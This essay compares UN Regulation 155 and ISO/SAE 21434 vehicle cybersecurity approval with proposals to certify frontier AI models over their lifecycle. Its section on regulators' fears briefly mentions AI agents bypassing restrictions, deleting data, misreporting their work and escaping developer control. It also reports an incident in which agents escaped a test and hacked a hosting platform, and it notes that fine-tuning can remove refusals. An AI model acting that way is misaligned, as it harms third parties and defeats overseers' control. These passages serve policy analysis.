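# Automotive cybersecurity type approval as a template for certifying frontier AI models over their lifecycle

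## Background on vehicle approval and frontier models

Type approval is an authority's decision, before a product is sold, that its design meets the rules. The maker may then sell every unit it builds to that design. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan regulate cars this way, and since 2021 type approval has covered cybersecurity as well as brakes and headlamps. Under UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), a carmaker must satisfy an authority that it can manage the risk of cyberattacks on its vehicles. The consolidated text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), applies that duty to a vehicle type from development until no vehicle of the type is in operation.

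Frontier AI models are general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the highest of their time. Like modern cars, they run on software that their makers keep changing after release, and attackers keep finding new weaknesses in them. No law applies the R155 scheme to such models. Whether a law should do so depends on how the scheme works and what kind of product a frontier model is.

### Type approval under the 1958 Agreement

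The legal basis is a treaty concluded in Geneva on 20 March 1958 (third revision, United Nations, 2016). It had 54 members in 2020 (EB, *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity and Software Updates for Connected Vehicles*). Under the treaty, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) develops technical "UN Regulations", each on one subject, such as braking or side impact. A new regulation passes unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. Each member then chooses which regulations to apply. It may keep its own national rules alongside them, but it must accept a UN approval as an alternative.

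A carmaker with a new model applies to the approval authority of one member country, such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). The authority can test the vehicle itself or designate a testing organisation, known as a technical service, to do it, but the authority remains responsible for the decision. The approval covers a type, meaning all vehicles that share certain essential characteristics, so the authority must also satisfy itself that the factory will keep producing vehicles that match the one examined. After the approval, the maker certifies that each vehicle it sells is identical to the approved product and marks it with a letter E in a circle and the number of the country that gave the approval.

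Every member that applies the regulation in question must admit a vehicle bearing the approval mark "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Countries give up a lot of control under this rule, since the manufacturer chooses the authority and a lax one could let a bad design into all of these countries. The treaty offers some protection by having all authorities work from the same technical text, holding technical services to common requirements, and letting any member demand the information on which another based its decision.

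An approval can also be withdrawn. A country that finds non-conforming vehicles on its roads informs the authority that approved them. If the vehicles fail the technical requirements, that authority has three months to get the fault corrected, which can be extended once by up to three months. If the fault remains, the authority must withdraw the approval temporarily or permanently. In the meantime, other members may ban the sale and use of the vehicles in their territory.

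The United States is outside the treaty and relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks and enforces afterwards. It has its own Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and does not officially recognise UN approvals, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* notes. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, buys and tests cars and can order recalls. For cybersecurity, Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, lists only NHTSA guidelines in the United States. An American carmaker can therefore bring a design to market sooner than a European one, which has to wait for outside approval, but it does so at its own risk.

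### How R155 and R156 came about

Carmakers had worried about physical security for decades. According to Telematics Wire's *New UN Automotive Regulations Target Cybersecurity, Software Updates*, cybersecurity became an everyday concern for them only in 2015, after two hackers in the United States showed that they could interfere with a Jeep's driving remotely. The Jeep's maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The risk extended to other cars. By 2020, a car could contain up to 150 electronic control units and about 100 million lines of code, and Forensic Magazine's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles* reported a projection of 300 million lines by 2030.

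Connected software created two problems for type approval. First, unlike a seat belt anchorage, a car's defences against hackers can become weaker after passing a test because someone has devised a new attack. Second, approval assumes that the car on the road is still the car that the authority examined, but a maker can now change the software of a whole fleet overnight over a wireless connection. Zastrow gives the need to update software throughout a vehicle's life as a reason for regulating updates.

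Japan had already acted on the second problem in May 2019, when it amended its road vehicle law to require manufacturers to get the transport minister's permission before distributing certain program changes that could make a car stop meeting the safety standards.

A UN task force with British, Japanese and American chairs prepared the rules, so the United States helped lead work on regulations that it does not apply. WP.29 adopted R155 and its companion on software updates, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), on 24 June 2020. They entered into force in January 2021, according to Inside Global Tech. R155 requires both approval of each vehicle type and a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), the company-wide processes for finding, treating and monitoring cyber risks. R156 requires a software update management system (SUMS), the processes for controlling and recording updates.

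Both regulations are unusual among vehicle requirements. The EU's table of these requirements lists R155 alongside immobilisers, alarms and speedometers. An assessor can check a speedometer against a known speed but can't check a car against an attack that no one has devised yet, so the assessor has to examine the company too. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the two regulations as audit-based and very different from conventional ones. Makers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people concerned.

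Adoption in Geneva did not by itself bind any carmaker. Each jurisdiction had to write the regulations into its own law, usually with one date for new types and a later one for all new vehicles, including those of older types. The main dates for ordinary mass-produced vehicles are these:

| Market and rule | New vehicle types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU, R155 | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
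| EU, R156 | 6 July 2022 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics; 7 July 2024 for the rest | 7 July 2026 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics |
| Great Britain, both | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
| Japan, both, cars with over-the-air updates | 1 July 2022 | 1 July 2024 |
| Japan, both, other cars | 1 January 2024 | 1 May 2026 in the original timetable |

The EU dates for R155 come from the consolidated legislation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and those for R156 come from the Vehicle Certification Agency. Vehicles built in stages by several companies, such as a van that a second company converts into an ambulance, have until 7 July 2029 to comply with R156 in both the EU and Great Britain.

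Britain was late to adopt cybersecurity requirements for type approval, and then postponed them. The government had proposed that they apply to new types from 1 February 2026. The Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme*, its response to a consultation, reports that most manufacturers and trade associations called that date overly ambitious. Some feared that the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) would have too much work to issue approvals in time, leaving them with cars they could not sell. The department moved the dates back by four months, and the VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) confirms 1 June 2026 as the first mandatory date. Cars built in small series remain exempt. Most respondents supported the exemption because they considered the risk minimal and thought compliance would cost small producers disproportionately more.

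Japan's timetable comes from the transport ministry (MLIT)'s *Ministerial Ordinance Partially Amending the Safety Standards for Road Vehicles* (2020). The timetable's last step is less clear than the table suggests. MLIT's *Postponement of Vehicle Safety and Environmental Standards in View of the Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) moved a cybersecurity and software-update deadline for models already in production from 1 September to 1 November 2026, because the earthquake had hit suppliers. The notice does not explain how the September deadline relates to the earlier date of 1 May 2026.

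### How developers build and offer frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips.

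The finished network can continue almost any text, and to do that well it must have learned a good deal of grammar, fact, programming and reasoning. Engineers did not write these abilities into it. A carmaker specifies what a brake controller should do before building it, whereas a model developer trains the model first and then tests it to find out what it can do. Models sometimes do things that their developers neither designed nor predicted, which researchers call emergent behaviour.

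Fine-tuning is further training that turns an already trained model into a product. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then gives it tasks and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long assignments and refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so anyone who can fine-tune the model again may be able to weaken or remove them.

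Most customers don't use the model on its own. The developer puts standing instructions before every conversation and adds filters, often smaller models, that screen requests and answers and block some of them. It may also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A model that can use tools repeatedly, choosing each step based on the previous result, works as an agent and can carry out a long task with little supervision. All these layers can change while the weights stay the same. For example, a company can enable last year's model to spend money by giving it access to the company's payment system, without changing the weights.

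A developer can offer the model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then log use, tighten a filter, cut off an abusive customer or replace one version with another overnight. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a private variant on those servers. The second is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Users can then run the model on their own machines, study it, adapt it to a language or trade that the developer neglected, and remove its refusals. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall the old copies. Carmakers have no real equivalent of either arrangement, because they sell physical objects that they can trace by number and recall but cannot replace all at once.

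### What regulators fear, and the question that follows

Regulators worry mainly about three kinds of harm from these models. One is misuse, where a person uses a capable model to break into computer systems, run frauds or get expert help with a biological weapon. The car industry is also exposed to this. In *Request to Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Advances in AI* (July 2026), Japan's associations of carmakers and parts makers, JAMA and JAPIA, warned their supply chain that attackers with frontier models could strike faster and on a larger scale. They named Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced in April. They also expected the same models to strengthen defence, and urged companies to prepare for vulnerabilities and repairs to arrive faster and in greater numbers.

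Another fear is that a model may cause harm without a malicious user. An agent given an ordinary task may bypass a restriction, delete something it should have kept or misreport its work. Regulators also consider the more extreme case of a capable model escaping its developer's control. Vehicle cybersecurity offers little precedent for these risks, because R155 covers protecting cars from attackers, and cars do not form their own plans.

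Model weights can also be stolen. They are files, and a thief who copies them gets the full result of training without the developer's filters, logs or ability to shut off access. For a hosted model, theft removes the main advantage of keeping it on a server.

People disagree about whether governments should put frontier models through a scheme like R155, which would certify the developer, approve each model and impose duties for as long as the model is in use. Supporters want an authority to examine the developer's processes and the model before release, and to keep the power to withdraw approval afterwards. Others want regulators to oversee the developer's conduct across all its models without approving each one. Opponents of mandatory approval would let developers release models on their own responsibility, and would rely on voluntary standards, liability and enforcement after the fact.

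## How R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 govern a vehicle from design to scrapping

Under R155, an approval authority must certify a carmaker's CSMS before the carmaker can apply for approval of a vehicle type. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a two-tier system. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain an R155 approval, so the authority learns about a parts supplier's weaknesses through the carmaker.

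R155 applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The current text dates from January 2025. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party has since agreed on a clarification of the scope, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027.

### The company certificate

The carmaker applies by submitting documents that describe its CSMS, along with a signed declaration that the necessary processes exist and will stay in place. Under paragraph 6.4, it must then demonstrate those processes "to the satisfaction of the Approval Authority or its Technical Service".

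Paragraph 7.2.2 sets out what the CSMS must cover, starting with three phases of a vehicle type's life. Development lasts until the authority approves the type, production lasts until the maker stops building it, and post-production lasts until the last vehicle is off the road. The maker needs processes for all three phases when it applies, so the authority assesses the post-production plans before the maker sells any vehicles of that type.

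Within those phases, the company must have processes to identify, rate and treat risks to its vehicles, and to check that the treatment worked. It also needs processes for testing, keeping the risk assessment current, detecting and responding to attacks, and giving investigators the data they need after an attack. Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires continual monitoring that includes vehicles after first registration and can detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, within the limits of owners' privacy rights.

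Paragraph 7.2.2.5 also requires the carmaker to show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. The carmaker can write security requirements into its contracts with direct suppliers and oblige them to do the same with theirs. The UN's guidance on interpreting R155 acknowledges that this becomes difficult further down the chain.

*Methods and criteria* (Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility, 2022) describes how one authority audits companies against these requirements. A commission of two or three people spends up to six days on the documents, five on preparation and five at the company. It scores each requirement 0, 1 or 2. A company fails if it gets a single zero or averages below 1.4. Without a zero, a company that averages at least 1.4 but less than 1.7 must make corrections and go through a second audit, and one that averages 1.7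 or more passes.

The Italian checklist follows the UN guidance, and many of its grounds for failing a company concern how the company behaves. A company should fail if staff routinely bypass the security processes to meet business goals, if it identifies risks once and never reviews them, or if known risks stay on a register for long periods because a senior manager has not made a decision. Documents alone would not reveal much of this, which is one reason the commission visits the company.

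The certificate lasts for at most three years. Under paragraph 6.8, the authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer does not. R155 sets no minimum frequency for these checks, but Italy does a surveillance audit at least every twelve months. Paragraph 6.9 requires the manufacturer to report any change that affects the relevance of the certificate, and the authority then decides whether to make new checks. To renew the certificate, the manufacturer must apply early enough for the authority to finish a new assessment before the current certificate expires.

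### Approving the vehicle type

Vehicles belong to the same type if they share the maker's type designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. Two versions of a car that differ only in their seats can therefore share an approval, but a version with a new kind of wireless connection may need its own.

Paragraph 7.3 contains the requirements for the vehicle type. The maker must hold a valid CSMS certificate that is relevant to the type. If a type of car, lorry or trailer was first approved before 1 July 2024 and the maker could not have developed it under its CSMS, the maker had only to demonstrate that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. For motorcycles, the same exception runs until 1 July 2029.

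The maker must then identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which covers the individual elements and their interactions with one another and with external systems. In practice, "exhaustive" means only that the maker has to consider every threat in Part A of the regulation's Annex 5, along with any other relevant risk. Under the UN guidance, it may conclude that a listed threat is irrelevant or negligible.

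Even a careful assessment can leave gaps. Yang and colleagues built a tool that uses large language models to identify attack paths from a detailed description of a vehicle's components. In four real automotive projects, it found 11 critical paths, which penetration tests confirmed and the carmakers and suppliers then closed.

Annex 5 sorts its threats into seven groups, which range from back-end servers and communication channels to people whom an attacker tricks into helping. Parts B and C match the threats with mitigations, on the vehicle and outside it respectively. Some examples from the text in the Official Journal of the European Union:

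| Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|
| 1.2: unauthorised internet access to a back-end server | M2: security controls on back-end systems to minimise unauthorised access |
| 4.1: forged messages to the vehicle | M10: the vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and intact |
| 16.1: manipulation of remote functions, such as a remote key | M20: security controls on systems that have remote access |
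| 28.2: debug ports or passwords left over from development | M23: best practices for software and hardware development |

The threats listed in R155 are concrete and match what attackers do. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examined ten published attacks on vehicle components and found that seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. R155's mitigations are much vaguer. M20, for example, requires security controls for remote-access systems but doesn't specify which ones or how strong they should be.

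Paragraph 7.3.4 requires the maker to protect the vehicle type against the risks it has identified. The mitigations must be "proportionate" and include every relevant one from Annex 5. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the maker must use another. The guidance allows this partly so that carmakers can adopt better defences as they appear. The vehicle also needs measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the maker's monitoring and preserve evidence for investigators. If the car can run aftermarket software, the maker must secure the part of the system that stores and runs it. Before approval, the maker must do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of all these measures.

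Under paragraph 5.1.1, the authority or its technical service reviews documents on suppliers, risks, design, test results and the handling of attacks. Under paragraph 5.1.2, it tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the maker has installed the measures it documented. It tests a sample of these measures, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. In Italy, the technical service chooses some of the physical tests already done during development and has them repeated under its supervision, normally with the help of outside experts. The ministry allows up to three days for the on-site assessment and up to two for the repeated tests.

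This makes the authority's testing depend heavily on the carmaker's analysis. If the carmaker wrongly rates a serious risk as low, the sample is less likely to include it. R155 offers some protection because the sample must not be limited to high-rated risks and the authority can compare the assessment with Annex 5. But an authority that repeats a few tests is mainly checking the carmaker's findings and has little time to look for other risks.

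Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped the exhaustive assessment, ignored a threat in Annex 5, failed to protect the type against a risk it had identified, left aftermarket software unsecured, or tested too little. Paragraph 5.1.4 also requires refusal if the maker has not supplied enough information to judge the type. The maker and its suppliers must disclose enough for proper checks, in confidence, even if this includes trade secrets.

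### Duties that continue after approval

Paragraph 7.4.1 requires the carmaker to report at least once a year what its monitoring has found, including relevant information on new attacks. The carmaker must also confirm that its mitigations still work and describe any further action it has taken. The authority verifies the report and can order the carmaker to fix a mitigation that has stopped working. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the carmaker's certificate.

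Under paragraph 8.1, a carmaker must also notify the authority of any change to an approved type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the documents that R155 requires. The authority can either accept that the existing approval still covers the modified type, or assess it further and, where relevant, demand a new test report. R156 adds its own rules for changes made through software updates.

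When a CSMS certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, paragraph 6.11 treats this as a modification of the approval of every vehicle type to which the CSMS was relevant. The authority must then reconsider those approvals, which do not lapse automatically. It may withdraw any whose conditions the maker no longer meets, and a valid certificate is one of those conditions. Suppose a carmaker builds eight types under one CSMS and disbands the team that monitors them, and the authority withdraws the certificate. The authority must reconsider all eight approvals, and the company cannot obtain a ninth until it has a certificate again.

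The authority can withdraw a manufacturer's certificate for bad management, even if nobody has yet hacked a car. This sanction may be too severe for ordinary use, because withdrawing a large manufacturer's certificate could halt the sale of most of its range. For smaller failings, the authority can order a repair or, under paragraph 10.1, withdraw the approval of a single vehicle type if the type or sample vehicles do not comply.

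### What ISO/SAE 21434 adds

R155 lists the processes a carmaker needs but gives little guidance on designing them. The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 provides much of that guidance. It covers risk management for the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from concept to decommissioning, without prescribing any specific technology (ISO/SAE, 2021). It also gives carmakers and suppliers a common vocabulary.

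R155 does not oblige a company to use ISO/SAE 21434, but the UN's interpretation document treats the standard as a possible basis for demonstrating compliance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that WP.29 updated that document in June 2022 to match the standard's final version and amended it a year later, after approval authorities had compared their practices in workshops. The Italian checklist shows which clauses of the standard correspond to each R155 requirement. Clauses 9 to 11 cover development, clause 12 covers production, and clauses 8, 13 and 14 can serve as evidence for the post-production phase.

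Clause 8, on continual activities, is the most relevant to vehicles already in use. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) divides it into monitoring, event evaluation, vulnerability analysis and vulnerability management. The company collects information from sources such as researchers and government bodies, and uses triggers, such as a supplier's name, to pick out relevant items. It then checks whether each item reveals a weakness in its products, analyses whether an attacker could exploit that weakness, and manages any resulting vulnerability.

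Clause 13 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers operations and maintenance, including incident response. Clause 14 covers the end of cybersecurity support and decommissioning. The UN guidance permits a carmaker's cybersecurity management system (CSMS) to include a plan to disconnect non-essential functions when support for a vehicle type ends.

Clause 15 contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the standard's method for deciding which risks need treatment. It runs roughly as follows:

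1. Define the item under study, meaning the components that together perform some function of the vehicle.
2. Identify its assets, such as a component or a stream of data, and what would harm a road user if an attacker compromised them. Each such harm is a damage scenario.
3. Rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy.
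4. Identify threat scenarios, which are the possible causes of the damage, and the attack paths, which are the sequences of actions that would bring it about.
5. Rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).
7. Avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

When a company shares a risk, or retains it because of some assumption, it records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. Yang and colleagues point out that updates, patches and replacement hardware change the system under analysis, so the company has to revise its TARA throughout the vehicle's life.

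### A worked example: the remote-unlock service

The standard does not prescribe a formula for feasibility, but an annex illustrates three approaches. The most detailed adds up points for the effort an attack would take. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) places these numbers in the informative, and therefore non-binding, parts of the standard. Breier and Hou give the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
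| Time needed | up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A high total means a difficult attack. Up to 13 points, feasibility is high; from 14 to 19 it is medium, from 20 to 24 low, and from 25 very low. The company then looks up the risk value in a matrix. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example:

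| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ISO/SAE 21434 applies its risk assessment method to a headlamp as an example. An attacker who breaks in over Bluetooth could switch off the lights at night and cause a collision. The impact is severe and the feasibility of the attack is medium, so the risk value is 4.

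In an invented example, a carmaker lets owners unlock their cars by phone. The app sends a request to the carmaker's server, which sends an unlock command to the car. The asset is that command, and the damage scenario is a thief opening a locked car and stealing its contents. The carmaker rates the financial impact on the owner as major. The threat scenario is that the server accepts a stranger's request as the owner's. In Annex 5, this falls under threats 1.2 and 16.1, with mitigations M2 and M20.

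During development, the carmaker's analysts believe that the server checks whether the account making a request belongs to the owner of the car. They estimate that getting around this check would take up to six months (17 points), an expert (6) and restricted information about the server (3). The window of opportunity is unlimited because the server is always reachable over the internet (0), and an ordinary computer is enough (0). The total is 26 points, so feasibility is very low and the risk value is 1. The carmaker retains the risk and records the ownership check as the reason.

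Two years after approval, a security researcher discovers that the check does not work, because the server verifies that the user has logged in but not that the car is theirs. Anyone with an account can replace their own car's identification number in the request with another car's. The researcher publishes the method. A proficient attacker can now copy it in less than a day using public information, which gives 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 points. Attack feasibility is therefore high, and the risk value rises to 4 even though the carmaker has not changed the code.

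The carmaker suspends remote unlocking to avoid the risk while it repairs the check. Finding another flaw would again take an expert up to six months, but the researcher's description of the server remains public. The new total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23 points, so feasibility is low and the risk value is 2.

| | At design | After publication | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 26 | 3 | 23 |
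| Feasibility | very low | high | low |
| Risk value (major impact) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Breier and Hou explain that the first attacker may need weeks or months to work out an attack, while a later attacker needs only the published procedure and the equipment. Smart card assessors therefore rate the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, so a single publication can suddenly turn a negligible risk into a serious one.

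The precision of the numbers is also somewhat misleading. If the analysts had originally estimated one month for the attack instead of six, the time score would have been 4 instead of 17, and the total 13. Feasibility would then have been high and the risk value 4 before the car went on sale. A reasonable disagreement about how long an expert needs can therefore change the risk value for a major impact from the lowest to the highest.

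The choice of method matters as much. A simpler method in the same annex is based only on where the attacker is. It rates every attack over a network as high and every attack needing physical access as very low, so it would have given the unlock service a 4 from the start. Breier and Hou found that the points method could give one hardware attack any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and what was already public. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp using a catalogue of known attacks and got 3 instead of the standard's 4. An authority that receives a risk value therefore needs to know which method and assumptions produced it.

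The matrix is also limited because it has no input for the number of cars affected. The same forged request might open one car or every connected car the company has sold, but the risk value stays at 4 unless the analysts raise the impact rating to reflect the larger number.

Under R155, the carmaker should detect the flaw the researcher published through its monitoring, revise the TARA, and repair the flaw within a "reasonable timeframe". Its next yearly report should cover the episode, or an earlier one if the authority needs to know sooner. It is less obvious whether the carmaker must also report the repair as a modification under paragraph 8.1, because the repair changes a server, not the cars. However, the repair does alter the risk assessment and mitigations that the carmaker documented for approval.

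EU law may impose a much tighter deadline on the same service. Medam reads the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, as covering a carmaker's app and the server functions it calls directly, including remote unlocking. Since 11 September 2026, the maker of a product covered by the act has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability. That duty would apply once the maker had reliable evidence that thieves had used the method, and a researcher's demonstration would not be enough. If another company had made the app, only a contract could oblige it to tell the carmaker about the flaw, because neither R155 nor the act would.

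### What R155 leaves to judgement

R155 does not define a "reasonable timeframe" in days. Under the UN guidance, the carmaker sorts threats and vulnerabilities by seriousness and sets its own deadlines for choosing a response and carrying it out, which it must be able to justify to the authority. For the unlock service, a carmaker could defend a deadline of a few days because it controls the server. A fault in a component that a workshop has to replace would reasonably take longer.

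"Proportionate" works similarly. The carmaker links each mitigation to a risk and explains why the mitigation is enough, or it may argue that a negligible risk needs none. The authority can reject the argument, but R155 contains no scale for judging it.

The regulation also sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. The guidance expects the risk that remains after treatment to fall within limits the manufacturer has stated. One carmaker might accept risk values up to 2 and another up to 3, and both could pass if they justified their limits and kept to them. The Italian scores do not provide such a level, because they measure how well a company meets the requirements and do not directly measure how likely an attack on its cars is to succeed.

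Regulators have criticised this flexibility. In May 2022, when China was drafting a national standard based on R155, its expert told the UN working party that the lack of pass/fail criteria caused difficulty, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Fixed criteria would make approvals easier to compare and refusals easier to defend, but they would also become outdated quickly. In the case of the unlock service, a rule based on the risk value at approval would have passed a server that any account holder could later misuse. R155 instead relies on the carmaker to keep reassessing its products and on the authority to recognise a poor justification, so the competence of authorities is unusually important.

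R155 deals only with attackers. It defines risk as the potential that a threat "will exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle" and so cause harm, and its Annex 5 lists ordinary software bugs as openings for an attack. The points in a TARA measure an attacker's time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. If a programming error alone unlocked a car's doors on a motorway, there would be no attack path to rate. Carmakers handle such malfunctions under a different standard, ISO 26262 on functional safety. An AI developer could use a TARA to assess the theft of a model or attempts to manipulate it, but not to score an action the model takes without an attacker's involvement.

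## The case for certifying frontier models in the same way

R155's method for rating risk assumes an attacker, so a government could not apply the regulation to frontier models unchanged. Supporters of approval care more about the regulation's structure. They want an outside authority to examine the developer and the model before release, and to keep its powers for as long as anyone uses the model.

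### Why supporters want approval

A company that buys access to a model can try it on its own work, but it can't inspect the training data, read the developer's unpublished test results or find out how often outsiders have got past the safeguards. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes AI systems as opaque because it is not clear why they produce the results they do, and adds that people often don't know a system is affecting them. People outside the sale know the least, and if criminals use a model to break into a hospital's records, the patients will have had no chance to choose or check the model.

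The committee also objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find the risks. R155 makes the carmaker answer to the authority for the whole vehicle, including suppliers' parts. An approval scheme for models would put the main duty on the developer for the same reason.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that without outside checks, safety rests on promises that developers make themselves. Even a developer that allows outside evaluation may control what the evaluators publish. The Labour MP Liam Byrne raised this with the prime minister in November. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside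 evaluator's publication. An AI authority with the same right to confidential information as a vehicle approval authority could read evidence withheld from the public.

So far, this argument supports inspection more than approval. A government could send in auditors and publish their findings but still let the developer decide when to release a model. The case for approval also depends on the claim that developers should have to provide evidence of safety before anyone gets hurt.

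Supporters want frontier models certified because of how bad the harm might be. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) attributes the interest in licensing to a worry that some harms could be severe, whereas liability applies only after they have happened. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives the example of an American company that checked a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and smell in 1937, then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a deadly compound used in antifreeze, and over 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

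The drug case supports approval about as strongly as any case could, because an existing toxicity test would have revealed the poison. The example from frontier models is less clear-cut. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), from the chair of the science committee, asked the responsible minister whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. The incident weakens the case for relying on those commitments, but it happened during testing, so an approval that applied only at release might not have prevented it.

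Supporters argue that the duties should also continue after certification, because a model that passes its tests can still turn out to be dangerous. Smith thinks many models will probably show new capabilities and weaknesses after careful evaluation, and would let regulators require developers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, calls in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) for protections that cover AI's entire supply chain and lifecycle, with a single regulator to enforce them. R155 already imposes continuing duties, which is why the carmaker in the remote-unlock example had to deal with a flaw discovered two years after approval. A developer that hosts its model is better placed than a carmaker to meet such a duty, since every request passes through its servers.

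Salvador points out that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and that they all follow much the same steps, so a regulator would have few applicants and would know when to check them. Competition also gives each company a reason to skimp on safety. If every developer had to pass the same tests before selling a model, none could get ahead by skipping them.

### Salvador's scheme and its aircraft model

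Salvador made the most detailed of these proposals, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. A company planning to train a model with more computation than some large threshold would have to pass two gates, one before training and one before deployment.

To pass the training gate, the developer describes the model, sets out a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow. The regulator verifies the safety and security measures that the two have agreed, then issues a training authorisation and monitors the training. During training, the regulator draws up the certification basis, a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.

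After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the requirements. If the model meets every requirement, it passes the deployment gate. The regulator then issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal use, and "instructions for continued safety", which set out what the developer must do after release.

R155 has no equivalent of the training gate. A carmaker needs no permission to design a car or build a prototype, and the authority examines development mainly through the company's certificate. A prototype on a private track endangers few people, but a half-trained model can already be worth stealing, and its developer can use it internally without ever selling it. Smith's proposal would start even earlier. In one version, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and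 OpenAI would need separate licences to train a model there and to deploy it.

In support of the aircraft model, Salvador notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. Type certification explains only part of this record, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent deaths. The figure excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and the 67 killed in a collision near Washington in January 2025.

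Salvador admits that the AI version faces five difficulties:

- A developer might evade the scheme by using a model without approval, for example inside the company.
- The regulator needs requirements that are specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready for release.
- Each requirement needs a reliable experiment.
- A threshold based on computation might fail to filter out safe models, which would then go through the process for nothing.
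- The process could burden developers enough to slow American innovation.

The requirements and the experiments look like the hardest of these. A regulator can adjust a threshold or hire more staff, but if nobody can write down what a safe model must do, or test for it, the approval means little. R155 avoids this problem by requiring "proportionate" mitigations and letting the carmaker justify them. That makes a scheme easier to start but leaves far more to the assessor's judgment. Salvador did not think regulators could start straight away in 2024, and urged them first to improve evaluation techniques, define when a model is ready for deployment and find better ways to track computing power.

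### The proposals of November 2026

In Britain, the argument has moved from think tanks to Parliament. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. This is some of the best evidence that outside testers can find faults in time. However, AISI cannot legally force a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to models has come under threat.

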